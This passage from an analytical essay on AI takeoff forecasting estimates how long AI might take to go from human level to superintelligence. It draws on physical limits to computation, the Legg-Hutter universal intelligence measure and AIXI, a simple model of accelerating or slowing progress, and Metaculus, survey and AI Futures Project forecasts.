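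Even severe coordination problems would delay the result by only a few years, unless $\lambda$ is close to zero. *Superintelligence 5* found little evidence on how much more intelligent human groups become as they grow. In the discussion below it, a reader named Phil Goetz argues that in science they become hardly any more intelligent. He counted significant advances on four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He guesses that the number of scientists grew by about as much, in which case total output didn't grow.

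Another reader, who worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), replies that the easy discoveries come first. The experiments in the first graphene paper, which led to a Nobel Prize, were fairly simple. A few years later, a publishable experiment required a stack of graphene and boron nitride layers with wires in exactly the right places, and was "insanely hard" to build. The reader doubts that science would progress as fast as it does now if we cut it back to its size in the 1700s.

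The graphene explanation seems at least as good as Goetz's. People who compile lists of great discoveries probably choose a similar number from each period even though science has grown, so his method would show output per scientist falling whether or not it really was. If discoveries are getting harder, that slows both human experts and AIs, so it needn't put the AIs at a disadvantage.

Copies lack some of the diversity that benefits human groups, whose members know different things and think in different ways. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how far a group of near-identical AIs could gain the same benefit, even with different instructions. If one copy overlooks an error because of a gap in its training, the other 299,999 may well overlook it too.

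### Work that has to be done in order

Some projects consist of long chains of steps, each depending on the one before. If the longest chain takes a person three years, 300,000 copies of an AI working at human speed can't finish the project in one year.

But 30,000 copies running at ten times human speed could divide up the work exactly as the 30,000 experts would and go through the same steps in the same order in a tenth of the time. If running a copy ten times as fast takes ten times as much computing power, they would need no more of it than the 300,000 slower copies. They would also avoid the extra coordination a larger group needs. *Superintelligence 5* makes the general point that a fast system can do anything a comparable collective can do, at least as well.

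Thinking faster doesn't shorten the wait for experiments, because cells take time to grow and patients take time to recover. Suppose the experts would spend seven of their ten years thinking and three waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks ten times as fast cuts the seven years to 0.7, but still needs 3.7 years in total. If it needs the same experiments, it can never finish in under three years, however fast it thinks. A better researcher might need fewer experiments, but some delays would remain, and Genewein and colleagues list the pace of the physical world among the limits on ASI. Their requirement of a tenfold speed-up is therefore hard to apply in fields such as medicine, where a system might fail to meet it however intelligent it was.

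### Problems that more minds don't solve

For some problems, each added element doubles the number of possible answers. If the only method is to try them all, eight billion copies can handle just 33 more elements than one copy in the same time. Human groups have the same difficulty, so this alone wouldn't stop an AI from passing them. But it shows why a clever shortcut can help more than a huge number of workers. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about chess programs, which became strong by getting better at choosing which moves to examine, because examining every possibility would take far too much computation.

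New concepts may be even harder to get by adding workers. Genewein and colleagues discuss their co-author Lerchner's "abstraction barrier" hypothesis, that AI trained mainly on human writing may only recombine concepts people already have and be unable to form fundamentally new ones. They imagine training a present-day model on the same amount of text, but limited to science from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could work out general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

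This thought experiment is less damaging than it looks. Nobody in Newton's youth could have worked out general relativity either, and people took more than two centuries to get from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's. Genewein and colleagues quote a fairer test from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which is whether an AI with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could find general relativity. Hassabis said in 2025 that AI clearly couldn't. AI systems have since produced new mathematical results, but Genewein and colleagues note that AI systems that prove new theorems are arguably still exploring within concepts that people supplied.

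They suggest that even if the barrier keeps each copy at about human level, a large enough group might still reach ASI. This is most plausible for work that people already know how to divide up, such as testing thousands of drug candidates or checking a huge body of software. It is less plausible when the best human result would come from one person's new idea, because their definition of ASI requires the AI to beat that person too. If enough tasks depend on such ideas, eight billion copies could do more intellectual work each year than all of humanity and still fall short of ASI.

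## How far away are the physical and mathematical limits?

Running eight billion human-level copies, one for every person alive, takes about ten orders of magnitude more effective compute than running one. Forethought estimated in March 2025 that AI could gain about 23 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits on Earth, and about 32 if it could use all the sun's energy. If either figure is roughly right, the limits endpoint is far beyond a system that runs eight billion copies.

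The gains could come from better software, better chips and more chips. Their effects multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. Forethought considers only what is physically possible and leaves out obstacles that people create, such as regulation. It warns that it is less confident in the methods and conclusions of rough notes like this one.

### Twelve orders of magnitude from software

Forethought estimates that a person's lifetime learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic). It compares this with the training of GPT-6, which was still hypothetical in March 2025. Assuming that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2, its training would take 10²⁹ FLOP, or 100,000 times as much as a person's learning. If each computation were as useful in GPT-6 as in a brain, people would be learning 100,000 times as efficiently, so software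 efficiency could still improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

The brain isn't the limit either. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, and they could learn from much better material. Brains also work within biological constraints, and evolution found their design by blind search. Forethought uses an estimate by Davidson and Houlden (2025) that better data and algorithms could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. That range comes largely from interviews in which people guessed how big each improvement might be. This brings the total to 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

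This total depends on the assumed size of GPT-6. *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, an informal estimate on the forum LessWrong, gives about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a leading model in 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ for one in 2028. Using these figures instead of 10²⁹ lowers the midpoint from 12 to about 10 or 11. But the comparison only works if the model is about as capable as a person. If it is much more capable, some of the extra training produced extra ability, and its software is less wasteful than it looks. For a takeoff interval, the relevant figure is the training compute of the first human-level AI, which nobody knows yet.

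The figure for human learning is no more certain. A brain that did the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second would use 10²⁴ in about 30 years, but nobody can measure a brain's rate in FLOP. If the true rate is ten times higher, software has one order of magnitude less room to improve. The figure also leaves out evolution, which gave the brain much of its structure before birth. A program that had to discover that structure might never learn with as little compute as a child does.

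### Six from chips

Landauer's principle sets the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, a single 0 or 1:

$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

Here $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and $T$ is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 K, erasing a bit takes about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

To turn erasures into arithmetic, Forethought considers an operation on 8-bit numbers. Two numbers go in and one comes out, so the operation loses at least 8 of its 16 bits. Intermediate steps lose a few more, and Forethought rounds the total to 10. The limit is therefore

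$$\frac{3 \times 10^{20} \text{ erasures per joule}}{10 \text{ erasures per operation}} = 3 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations per joule}$$

Chips in 2025 performed about 10¹³ operations per joule. The limit is three million times higher, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought counts as 6.

Only about two of the six are available with the present kind of chip. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the limit for these chips from the energy they must use to switch their transistors and charge the wires between them. Combining plausible ranges for each quantity gives a central estimate of 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, which puts the limit between 40 and 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

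The other four orders of magnitude need a new kind of chip, which might not remove all the obstacles. Ho and colleagues estimate that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum, because at the minimum, heat would randomly flip bits too often. If new chips needed the same margin, the 6.5 orders of magnitude would shrink to between 4.5 and 5.5. They also estimate that even a 4-bit operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors, so Forethought's figure of 10 erasures for an 8-bit operation looks optimistic.

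A computer that didn't erase information could use less energy than Landauer's limit. The logical operation AND returns 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. A result of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the operation loses information. If the circuit also outputs the inputs unchanged, it loses nothing, and there is no minimum amount of energy it must use. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do every computation in this reversible way. Forethought mentions the possibility but doesn't include it in the six.

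### Five from energy on Earth, or fourteen from the sun

Forethought measures chip production by the energy available to run the chips. Multiplying this estimate, in joules per second, by the estimate for chip technology, in operations per joule, gives operations per second.

Data centres used 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10 to 20% of that, so AI's share was about 0.1 to 0.3%. Forethought thinks this share could grow 100-fold, to between 10 and 30%. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy that the economy captures by a factor of about 3,000. Together, these changes would increase AI's energy use by a factor of 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the energy the sun gives off would add another factor of a billion, bringing the total to about 14 orders of magnitude.

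Forethought then adds up the gains for three kinds of "intelligence explosion", each driven by AI improving different parts of its own supply:

| What AI improves | Sum | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 12 | 12 |
| Software and chip technology | 12 + 6 | 18 |
| Software, chip technology and chip production on Earth | 12 + 6 + 5 | 23 |
| The same, with all the sun's energy | 12 + 6 + 14 | 32 |

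The total ranges from 16 to 35, depending on the assumptions. It is 16 with 9 for software, 2 for chips made with present technology, and 5 for energy on Earth. It is 35 with 15 for software, 6 for chips, and 14 for energy, which means using all the sun's energy. Forethought stresses that the limits might be even higher.

The sums also mix two starting points, because Forethought measures the room for better software from GPT-6 but the room for hardware from early 2025. Training a model with 10²⁹ FLOP would take far more computing power than developers had in early 2025, so they would have used up some of the room for hardware before GPT-6 existed. The distance from human-level AI is therefore probably shorter than the totals suggest, unless human-level AI arrives without much more hardware.

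### How much could one kilogram compute?

Landauer's limit concerns the energy a computer turns into heat. Physics also limits how fast a computer can work and how much it can store, even if it wastes no energy. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd (2000) calculated both limits for a one-kilogram, one-litre computer, which he called the "ultimate laptop".

The limit on speed comes from quantum mechanics. A system with average energy $E$ needs a minimum time to change from one distinguishable state to another, so it can perform at most

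$$\frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

operations a second, where $\hbar$ is Planck's reduced constant. If all of the kilogram's mass became usable energy, the maximum would be about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't raise it, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly. Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit earlier, but Lloyd notes that critics accused him of misreading the uncertainty principle.

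The Bekenstein bound limits the information a region can store to an amount proportional to the region's radius multiplied by the energy inside it. For a kilogram in a sphere with a radius of five centimetres, the bound is about 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's laptop would hold far less, about 2 × 10³¹ bits, because he models it as a litre of hot radiation, and only a black hole reaches the bound.

Nobody is likely to build the ultimate laptop, because its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion and removing errors alone would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the sun. Lloyd also considers ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, and puts its limit at about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Even after accounting for the many elementary operations in each FLOP, the gap is around 20 orders of magnitude, compared with the six that Forethought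 allows for chip technology.

The gap is so much larger because Lloyd assumes nearly perfect, reversible operation. If each of the 10⁴⁰ operations erased a single bit at Landauer's minimum energy, the kilogram would need 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a million times what humanity uses today. Without reversible computing, the energy supply would limit computation long before Lloyd's speed limit did. Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone will ever reach his limits. "Near the limits of physics" could therefore mean very different machines depending on which limit we choose.

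### A score for intelligence

All of these limits apply to computation, and a computer can do a great deal of it without being intelligent. The mathematical version of the limits endpoint concerns performance instead. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, begin with the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn it into a formula:

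$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

$\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the score, and $\pi$ is the agent, which can be any system that receives information and chooses actions. Each $\mu$ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent repeatedly guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins money when it is right. $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is agent $\pi$'s expected total reward in environment $\mu$.

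$K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A simple loop can print a trillion zeros, so they have a short description, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

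Legg and Hutter justify these weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula, $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$, fits the first four numbers equally well but gives 58 next. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that expect simple patterns.

Because the sum covers so many environments, narrow skill adds little to the score. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, would score below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. The table is useful in almost every environment, whereas Deep Blue can only play chess.

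They don't know how people would score on this scale. They suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the brain deals with human senses. So although the score has a definite maximum, nobody can say how far above human level that maximum is.

### The agent that nobody can build

AIXI, the formal version of Universal AI, is the agent with the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with simple ones more likely. After each observation, it updates these probabilities, considers every possible future, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

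AIXI has the highest weighted average, but it can do worse than other agents in particular environments. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to $10 notes one at a time and asks "Yes or No?" Answering "Yes" wins each of the first twelve notes, but on the thirteenth the questioner shoots anyone who says "Yes". A player who has sensibly learned to say "Yes" is killed, while one who failed to notice the pattern may survive.

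AIXI can't exist as a program because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Confirming that a description is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time without producing anything, and no general method can determine whether they will eventually finish. Even if $K$ were known, considering every possible future would take an impractical amount of computation.

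A program can still approximate AIXI by testing only descriptions up to a certain length and stopping each one after a certain time. With more computing power, it can raise both cutoffs and get closer to AIXI. Genewein and colleagues say such algorithms are guaranteed to improve, but that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of compute for steady gains in intelligence.

Each extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs to test. If each test takes the same amount of compute, the 23 orders of magnitude of extra compute in Forethought's estimate would allow only 76 more bits, about what a computer uses to store a ten-letter word. Using all the sun's energy would raise this to 106 bits. Practical systems would have to approach AIXI by searching more cleverly, which Genewein and colleagues describe as an active area of research.

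A fair comparison between AIXI and a trained model would have to give both the same information, because the model was trained on a large part of the internet, while AIXI starts with no data. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a method of learning, so its counterpart is the whole process of building and training a model. A specialised model could also beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, although AIXI would win once the set became broad enough.

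### Does the score count the right tasks?

Most computable environments are irrelevant to anything people want. An agent could raise its average score across them by getting better at billions of pointless games while remaining useless at medicine. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, acknowledge the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for AI meant to be useful in ours.

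They reply that one could limit the score to tasks of current and future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal, but one could instead keep every task and give more weight to those that matter. They also say that they use the score to show what happens as the range of tasks keeps widening, and don't use it literally.

The reply preserves the score as a way of thinking about general intelligence, but it weakens the case for using it as an endpoint. The mathematical limit was appealing partly because, unlike the best-human endpoint, it didn't require a list of tasks. If people have to decide which tasks matter, they need a list again. Changing the weights also generally changes the endpoint, because the agent that maximizes the score with one set of weights usually won't maximize it with another.

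*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the weights for a different reason. It supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the formula. Another common objection is based on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats any other when averaged equally over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply because their average is unequal. That makes the choice of weights essential, since with equal weights there might be no best agent.

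The weights also depend on the reference machine, the programming language used to measure $K$. An interpreter lets a program in one language run in another, so description lengths differ by at most the interpreter's fixed length. A 100-bit interpreter can therefore change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter expect the choice of language to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the language is reasonably simple. They admit that changing the language can change which agent scores higher and that no elegant solution exists.

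### How near is near?

No system can reach AIXI, and no computer is likely to reach the physical limits exactly, so the limits endpoint has to be some fraction of the maximum. Forethought's limit, for example, is 23 orders of magnitude above the start. On a linear scale, 90% of the way there is 90% of the maximum effective compute, or 22.95 orders of magnitude above the start. On a logarithmic scale, it is 90% of the 23 orders of magnitude, or 20.7, which is only 0.5% of the maximum effective compute.

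A forecaster could reasonably measure the distance to the limit on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. Researchers usually count effective compute logarithmically, and on that scale a system at 0.5% of the limit is close to it. But the system could still become 200 times more powerful, and most people wouldn't call that "near the limit".

Uncertainty about the limit makes this worse. The total on Earth is 20 with Forethought's lowest figure for software, so a system could never reach 20.7. With the highest figure, the total is 26, and 20.7 is 80% of the way there.

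A fraction of AIXI's score is no easier to interpret. If the shortest description of an environment is 1,000 bits long, its weight in the score is about 10⁻³⁰¹. If one agent was perfect in this environment and another was useless, but they performed equally well in all others, their scores would still agree to 300 decimal places. The environment might be a detailed model of a disease, so an agent could have 99.99% of AIXI's score and lack an ability that people care about very much.

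Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the score as "only asymptotically computable", so a practical test can only approximate it. Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent on a large sample of environments and replacing $K$ with a computable measure that also takes running time into account. Such a test could compare two agents, but its results would depend on the sample and on the replacement for $K$.

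### Limits that computing power doesn't remove

Useful ability might stop growing long before computing power does. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on ASI, and only the first, fundamental physics, is mainly about how much a computer can compute. It includes the Landauer, Bremermann and Bekenstein limits and the speed of light.

Two other limits concern the outside world. First, an AI would have to wait for the results of experiments it can't simulate accurately enough. Second, moving matter takes time and energy, so AI researchers would still have to wait for someone to manufacture better chips, for example. Some logically possible arrangements of matter can't be made at all with finite space and energy.

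A fourth limit is ignorance. No instrument is perfectly precise, and in a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubled every two days, measurements a million times as precise would extend the useful forecast by only 40 days. Once a computer had made full use of the measurements, more computing power would not improve the forecast. A system that had reached the limits of computation could still become more capable if people gave it better data.

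The last two limits come from mathematics. Some problems become impractically slow to solve as they grow, however fast the computer is. Genewein and colleagues add that these results often describe the worst case, and that approximate methods can do well in practice. The second limit comes from logic. No program can answer certain questions, such as whether any given program will eventually stop.

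AI progress could level off for any of these reasons, and people might then mistake the plateau for the limits endpoint. But the list doesn't show which abilities will stop improving, or when. Genewein and colleagues say it gives no easy way to predict whether an ASI could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain, or restore the climate to its pre-industrial state.

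## How much longer does the interval get when the endpoint moves up?

A higher endpoint always makes the interval longer, but the extra time could be anything from days to centuries, depending on how the speed of progress changes. Each order of magnitude of effective compute could take less time than the one before if AI does more and more of the research, or more time if good ideas become harder to find.

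A small model makes the difference concrete. Suppose the first order of magnitude after human-level AI takes one year, which is close to the present rate, and each later one takes $r$ times as long as the one before. The time needed for $n$ orders of magnitude, in years, is

$$T(n) = 1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1} = \frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

When $r = 1$, every order of magnitude takes a year and the total is simply $n$.

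| Orders of magnitude to the endpoint | $r = 0.7$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 6 | 2.9 years | 6 years | 9.9 years |
| 12 | 3.3 years | 12 years | 40 years |
| 23 | 3.3 years | 23 years | 326 years |

The distances of 1 and 6 are assumed values for an endpoint a little above the start and one well above the best humans. The other two are Forethought's estimates of how much room there is to improve through better software alone (12) and through better software, better chips and more energy on Earth (23).

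If progress accelerates, the choice of endpoint hardly matters beyond the first few orders of magnitude. With $r = 0.7$, the total cannot exceed $1/(1 - r)$, or 3.3 years, and moving the endpoint from 12 orders of magnitude to 23 adds 16 days. If progress slows, with $r = 1.2$, the same move adds 287 years.

The model can also be used to estimate how much time the margin in the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence adds. Redwood Research guessed that each order of magnitude adds about 1.2 standard deviations of ability. At that rate, an AI that starts level with the median researcher needs 2.6 orders of magnitude to match the best of 1,000 researchers, and 7.7 to exceed the best by twice the gap between the best and the median. The margin therefore adds about one year to the interval when $r = 0.7$, five years when $r = 1$, and twelve when $r = 1.2$.

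### Where the ratios come from

Both 0.7 and 1.2 come from the AI Futures Project, which applies them to a slightly different quantity, the number of times faster AI research goes with AI's help than without it. Each figure is the ratio of the time one doubling of this speed-up takes to the time the previous doubling took. In the model behind *AI 2027*, the project's April 2025 scenario, the ratio is about 0.7. In the median case of its December 2025 model, the ratio is about 1.2 if AI improves only in research taste and has no extra computing power.

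The earlier model derived its ratio from one number, the returns to research, which we can call $\rho$. Doubling the total research done so far doubles the speed-up $\rho$ times. To double the speed-up once, the total must therefore grow by a factor of $2^{1/\rho}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1/\rho}$ times as much research as the last. But research now goes twice as fast, so the time changes by a factor of

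$$\frac{2^{1/\rho}}{2} = 2^{1/\rho - 1}$$

When $\rho = 1$, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes equally long. The project used 1.56 and 2.77 for $\rho$ at different points, which make each doubling take 0.78 and 0.64 times as long as the one before, respectively. The December model replaces $1/\rho$ with 0.315/0.248, or 1.27, so each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before.

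Most of the change comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste. The project based the new estimate on how fast AI systems have moved through the human range on a variety of measures. This is better than a guess, but the model then applies the estimate to systems above the human range, where nobody has observed the rate.

Doublings also get faster, not slower, in 38% of the project's simulations, and in 17% the ratio is below 0.7. These figures leave out growth in computing power, which speeds up takeoff in the full model. The column for $r = 1.2$ is therefore probably too slow while companies are still buying many more chips each year. It may be more accurate later, when they can no longer afford such increases.

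The results also depend heavily on the unit to which the borrowed ratios are applied. The table applies them to each order of magnitude of effective compute, which contains about 3.3 doublings. If we applied them to each doubling instead, the ratio from one order of magnitude to the next would be 0.31 or 1.83, and covering 23 orders of magnitude would take 1.4 years or more than a million years. Both figures are too extreme to use as forecasts, but acceleration makes the endpoint matter less with either unit.

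### Progress that speeds up and then slows down

The ratio is unlikely to stay constant all the way to the physical limits. With $r = 0.7$, the 23rd order of magnitude would take about three and a half hours. Getting that far requires new chip factories and solar power stations, which nobody could build in that time, however good the designs were.

Suppose instead that progress accelerates for six orders of magnitude, with $r = 0.7$, and then slows down, with $r = 1.2$. The first six orders of magnitude take 2.9 years, as before. Reaching 12 takes 4.9 years in total, and reaching 23 takes 24 years. A forecaster who expects this pattern can treat the lower endpoints as almost interchangeable, but would badly underestimate the time to the limits endpoint by using the same interval for it.

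Progress could also slow down for the first six orders of magnitude and then accelerate, if AI becomes useful for the hardest research only after it is well above the best humans. With the same two ratios, the totals are 9.9 years for 6 orders of magnitude, 15.1 for 12 and 15.7 for 23. Moving the endpoint from 6 to 12 then adds about five years, and moving it from 12 to 23 adds less than one.

### Two endpoints on Metaculus

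Published forecasts would be a useful check if people had estimated the time to several endpoints from the same start. Two questions on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, come close, as both start from "weak AGI". In *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, Barnett asks how long until the first "superintelligent oracle". In this literature, an oracle is an AI that answers questions rather than acting in the world. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, a user called casens (2021) asks about the first "superintelligent AI".

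To meet the criteria for superintelligent AI, a system must be able to do anything that humans could do in 2021, at least as well as the best humans in each field. It doesn't have to surpass them, but "anything" includes physical work, so it has to match professional footballers and brain surgeons. It may do this by designing a separate system for each job, so the question counts part of what Bostrom calls indirect reach.

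Weak AGI is probably a lower starting point than the one used here. Its criteria are a short list of tests, including one on the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and a system could pass them while being worse than the median person at many kinds of work. But both questions start from weak AGI, so the lower starting point shouldn't account for much of the difference between them.

The medians below are in months, with the middle half of the forecast distribution in brackets where it is available.

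| Date of forecast | Time to superintelligent oracle | Time to superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 19.7 (4.5–119) | 42.2 (12–142) |
| Early 2025 | 19.1 (5.0–98) | |
| July 2025 | | 29.9 (8.2–120) |
| October 2025 | 22.4 (5.0–159) | 32.6 (9.5–135) |
| November 2025 | 21.2 | |
| 2026 | | 28.1 (8.5–117) |

In late 2024, the median time to superintelligent AI was more than twice the median time to an oracle, a difference of 22.5 months. By October 2025 the difference was 10.2 months. Neither definition had changed, so the 22.5-month gap can't reflect only the distance between the endpoints.

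Some of the change may come from new forecasters, though existing ones could also have changed their minds. Between those dates, the number of forecasters rose from 283 to 332 on casens' superintelligent AI question, but only from 231 to 240 on Metaculus' oracle question. At most 240 of the 332 could have answered both questions, so at least 92 forecast superintelligent AI but not the oracle.

At the upper ends of the October 2025 ranges, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that an oracle would take longer than 159 months and the same chance that superintelligent AI would take longer than 135 months. This order is odd because a superintelligent AI must, among other things, answer questions as well as the best humans. Unless the oracle has to do much better than that, it shouldn't arrive later.

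Forecasts within each question also differ by much more than the gap between the medians, so "about two and a half years" is a poor summary of them. For superintelligent AI, the middle half of the October range runs from under ten months to more than eleven years. In late 2024, forecasters gave a 2% chance to an interval of less than about a day and an 11% chance to one of more than 50 years. By July 2025, the Metaculus median had fallen by a year, but the chance of more than 50 years was 12%. For the oracle, the Metaculus forecast in early 2025 was about a 15% chance of more than 30 years.

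Metaculus forecasts are also hard to combine. In 2026, the median date for weak AGI was September 2027. Adding 28.1 months gives January 2030 for superintelligent AI. That is ten months before the median date for the first "general AI system", November 2030, even though a general AI system should be an easier target than an AI that equals the best humans at everything.

Part or all of this inversion could be an artefact of adding medians. When forecasts have long upper tails, the median date for superintelligence would be later than the sum suggests. An older case is harder to explain this way. A commenter in the forum thread *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* was puzzled by an 11-year gap between the forecasts for weak and general AI, when superintelligence was supposed to follow the first AGI by about ten months. The person who replied called this an inconsistency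 that people had already pointed out at least twice.

### What researchers expected

Surveys of researchers give much longer intervals. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013, including conference participants and highly cited AI researchers. They asked respondents to suppose that AI could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and to estimate how likely machine intelligence was to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point and within thirty. The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty. Among the highly cited researchers alone, the medians were 5% and 50%.

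AI Impacts, a research group, asked a similar question of researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The interval started when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It ended with machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions", which AI Impacts explained as vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. In 2016, the median estimates were a 10% chance of reaching the endpoint within two years of the start and a 50% chance within thirty years. In 2022, the median estimates for the same periods were 10% and 60%.

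A difference in respondents could account for the whole drop from 75% in the earlier survey to 50% in 2016, although the 2016 endpoint was also stricter ("all professions" rather than "most"). Within the earlier survey, the highly cited researchers also gave 50%, and they answered the same question as everyone else.

The words "vastly cheaper" should also have made the AI Impacts endpoint easy to reach. If the cost of running an AI halved every two years, it would fall by a factor of more than 30,000 in thirty years. Machines that began slightly cheaper than people would end up vastly cheaper without becoming more intelligent. A 60% chance looks low for that, so many respondents may have considered only ability.

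Wording has changed the answers to related questions by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify by the definitions alone. A difference of a few decades between two surveys may also have little to do with their endpoints.

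### From automated coder to superintelligence

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, measures from the automated coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff, to ASI as the project defines it, with a margin over the best humans. With his settings, the December 2025 model gives a 26% chance that this interval is shorter than one year and a 43% chance that it is shorter than three. He raises these to 30% and 60% to account for things the model leaves out.

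Lifland adjusts the three-year figure more, mainly because the model leaves out AI's automation of hardware design and production and of the wider economy. This automation takes longer to affect progress than better software does, so it matters most when software alone doesn't produce a fast takeoff. Lifland also expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer experiments. He thinks unknown errors in the model probably make takeoff look too fast, but gives the other considerations more weight.

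With the same start and endpoint, the chance of an interval longer than three years falls from 57% to 40% because Lifland's beliefs about progress differ from the model's assumptions. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, makes a similar adjustment to his own version, but he trusts the model less on takeoff than on when AI will reach its first milestones.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that by April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI, the system that at least matches top experts nearly everywhere, also shifted earlier by about 1.5 years, so the gap between each forecaster's median dates for the two milestones hardly changed.

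We would expect this from the evidence behind the update. AI systems were completing longer coding tasks than the forecasters had expected, and coding agents had become much more useful. That is good evidence about when automated coders will arrive, but much weaker evidence about how research will go once AI does all of it. In December, Kokotajlo had expected little new evidence about takeoff speeds during the following year.

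The project's best-known interval comes from *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland says that making the takeoff twice as fast or slow would have required extensive rewriting, so the team changed little once it had a draft. The detailed takeoff forecast came later and affected where milestones fell relative to one another, but it mostly explained the team's reasoning. The scenario and the forecast are therefore not two independent estimates.

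The interview also shows how easily people can forget which endpoint a date refers to. Asked why superhuman AI arrives in 2027, Lifland replies that the answer depends on the milestone. He recalls 2027 as Kokotajlo's median for AGI when they began writing, then adds that it might have been his median for superintelligence, or that his median for superintelligence might have been 2030.

### Endpoint, start or beliefs?

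We can compare these forecasts by the probability each gives to an interval of less than three years. Lifland gave this probability directly. The other values in the table come from fitting a log-normal distribution to the published figures, so they are approximate.

| Forecast | Start | Endpoint | Chance of less than 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | typical human level in most professions | greatly surpasses every human in most professions | 16% |
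| AI Impacts, 2022 | better and cheaper than workers at every task | vastly better than humans at all professions | 15% |
| Metaculus, 2026 | weak AGI | at least equal to the best humans at every task | 55% |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland's adjusted forecast | automated coder | twice the gap above the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | 60% |

Lifland's interval is much shorter than the one in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and their different starting points can't explain why. His interval probably starts earlier, because an AI might be able to do all of a company's coding while still being worse than a typical lawyer or manager. An earlier start should make his interval longer.

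The endpoints don't explain it well either. Lifland's AI must be far above the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, whereas the survey asked about most professions. The comparison isn't exact, because the survey didn't define how much better "greatly surpasses" means, and some professions involve physical work. But the survey's endpoint doesn't look hard enough, compared with Lifland's, to explain a drop from 60% to 16%. The respondents probably expected slower progress, which is unsurprising given that they answered more than a decade earlier.

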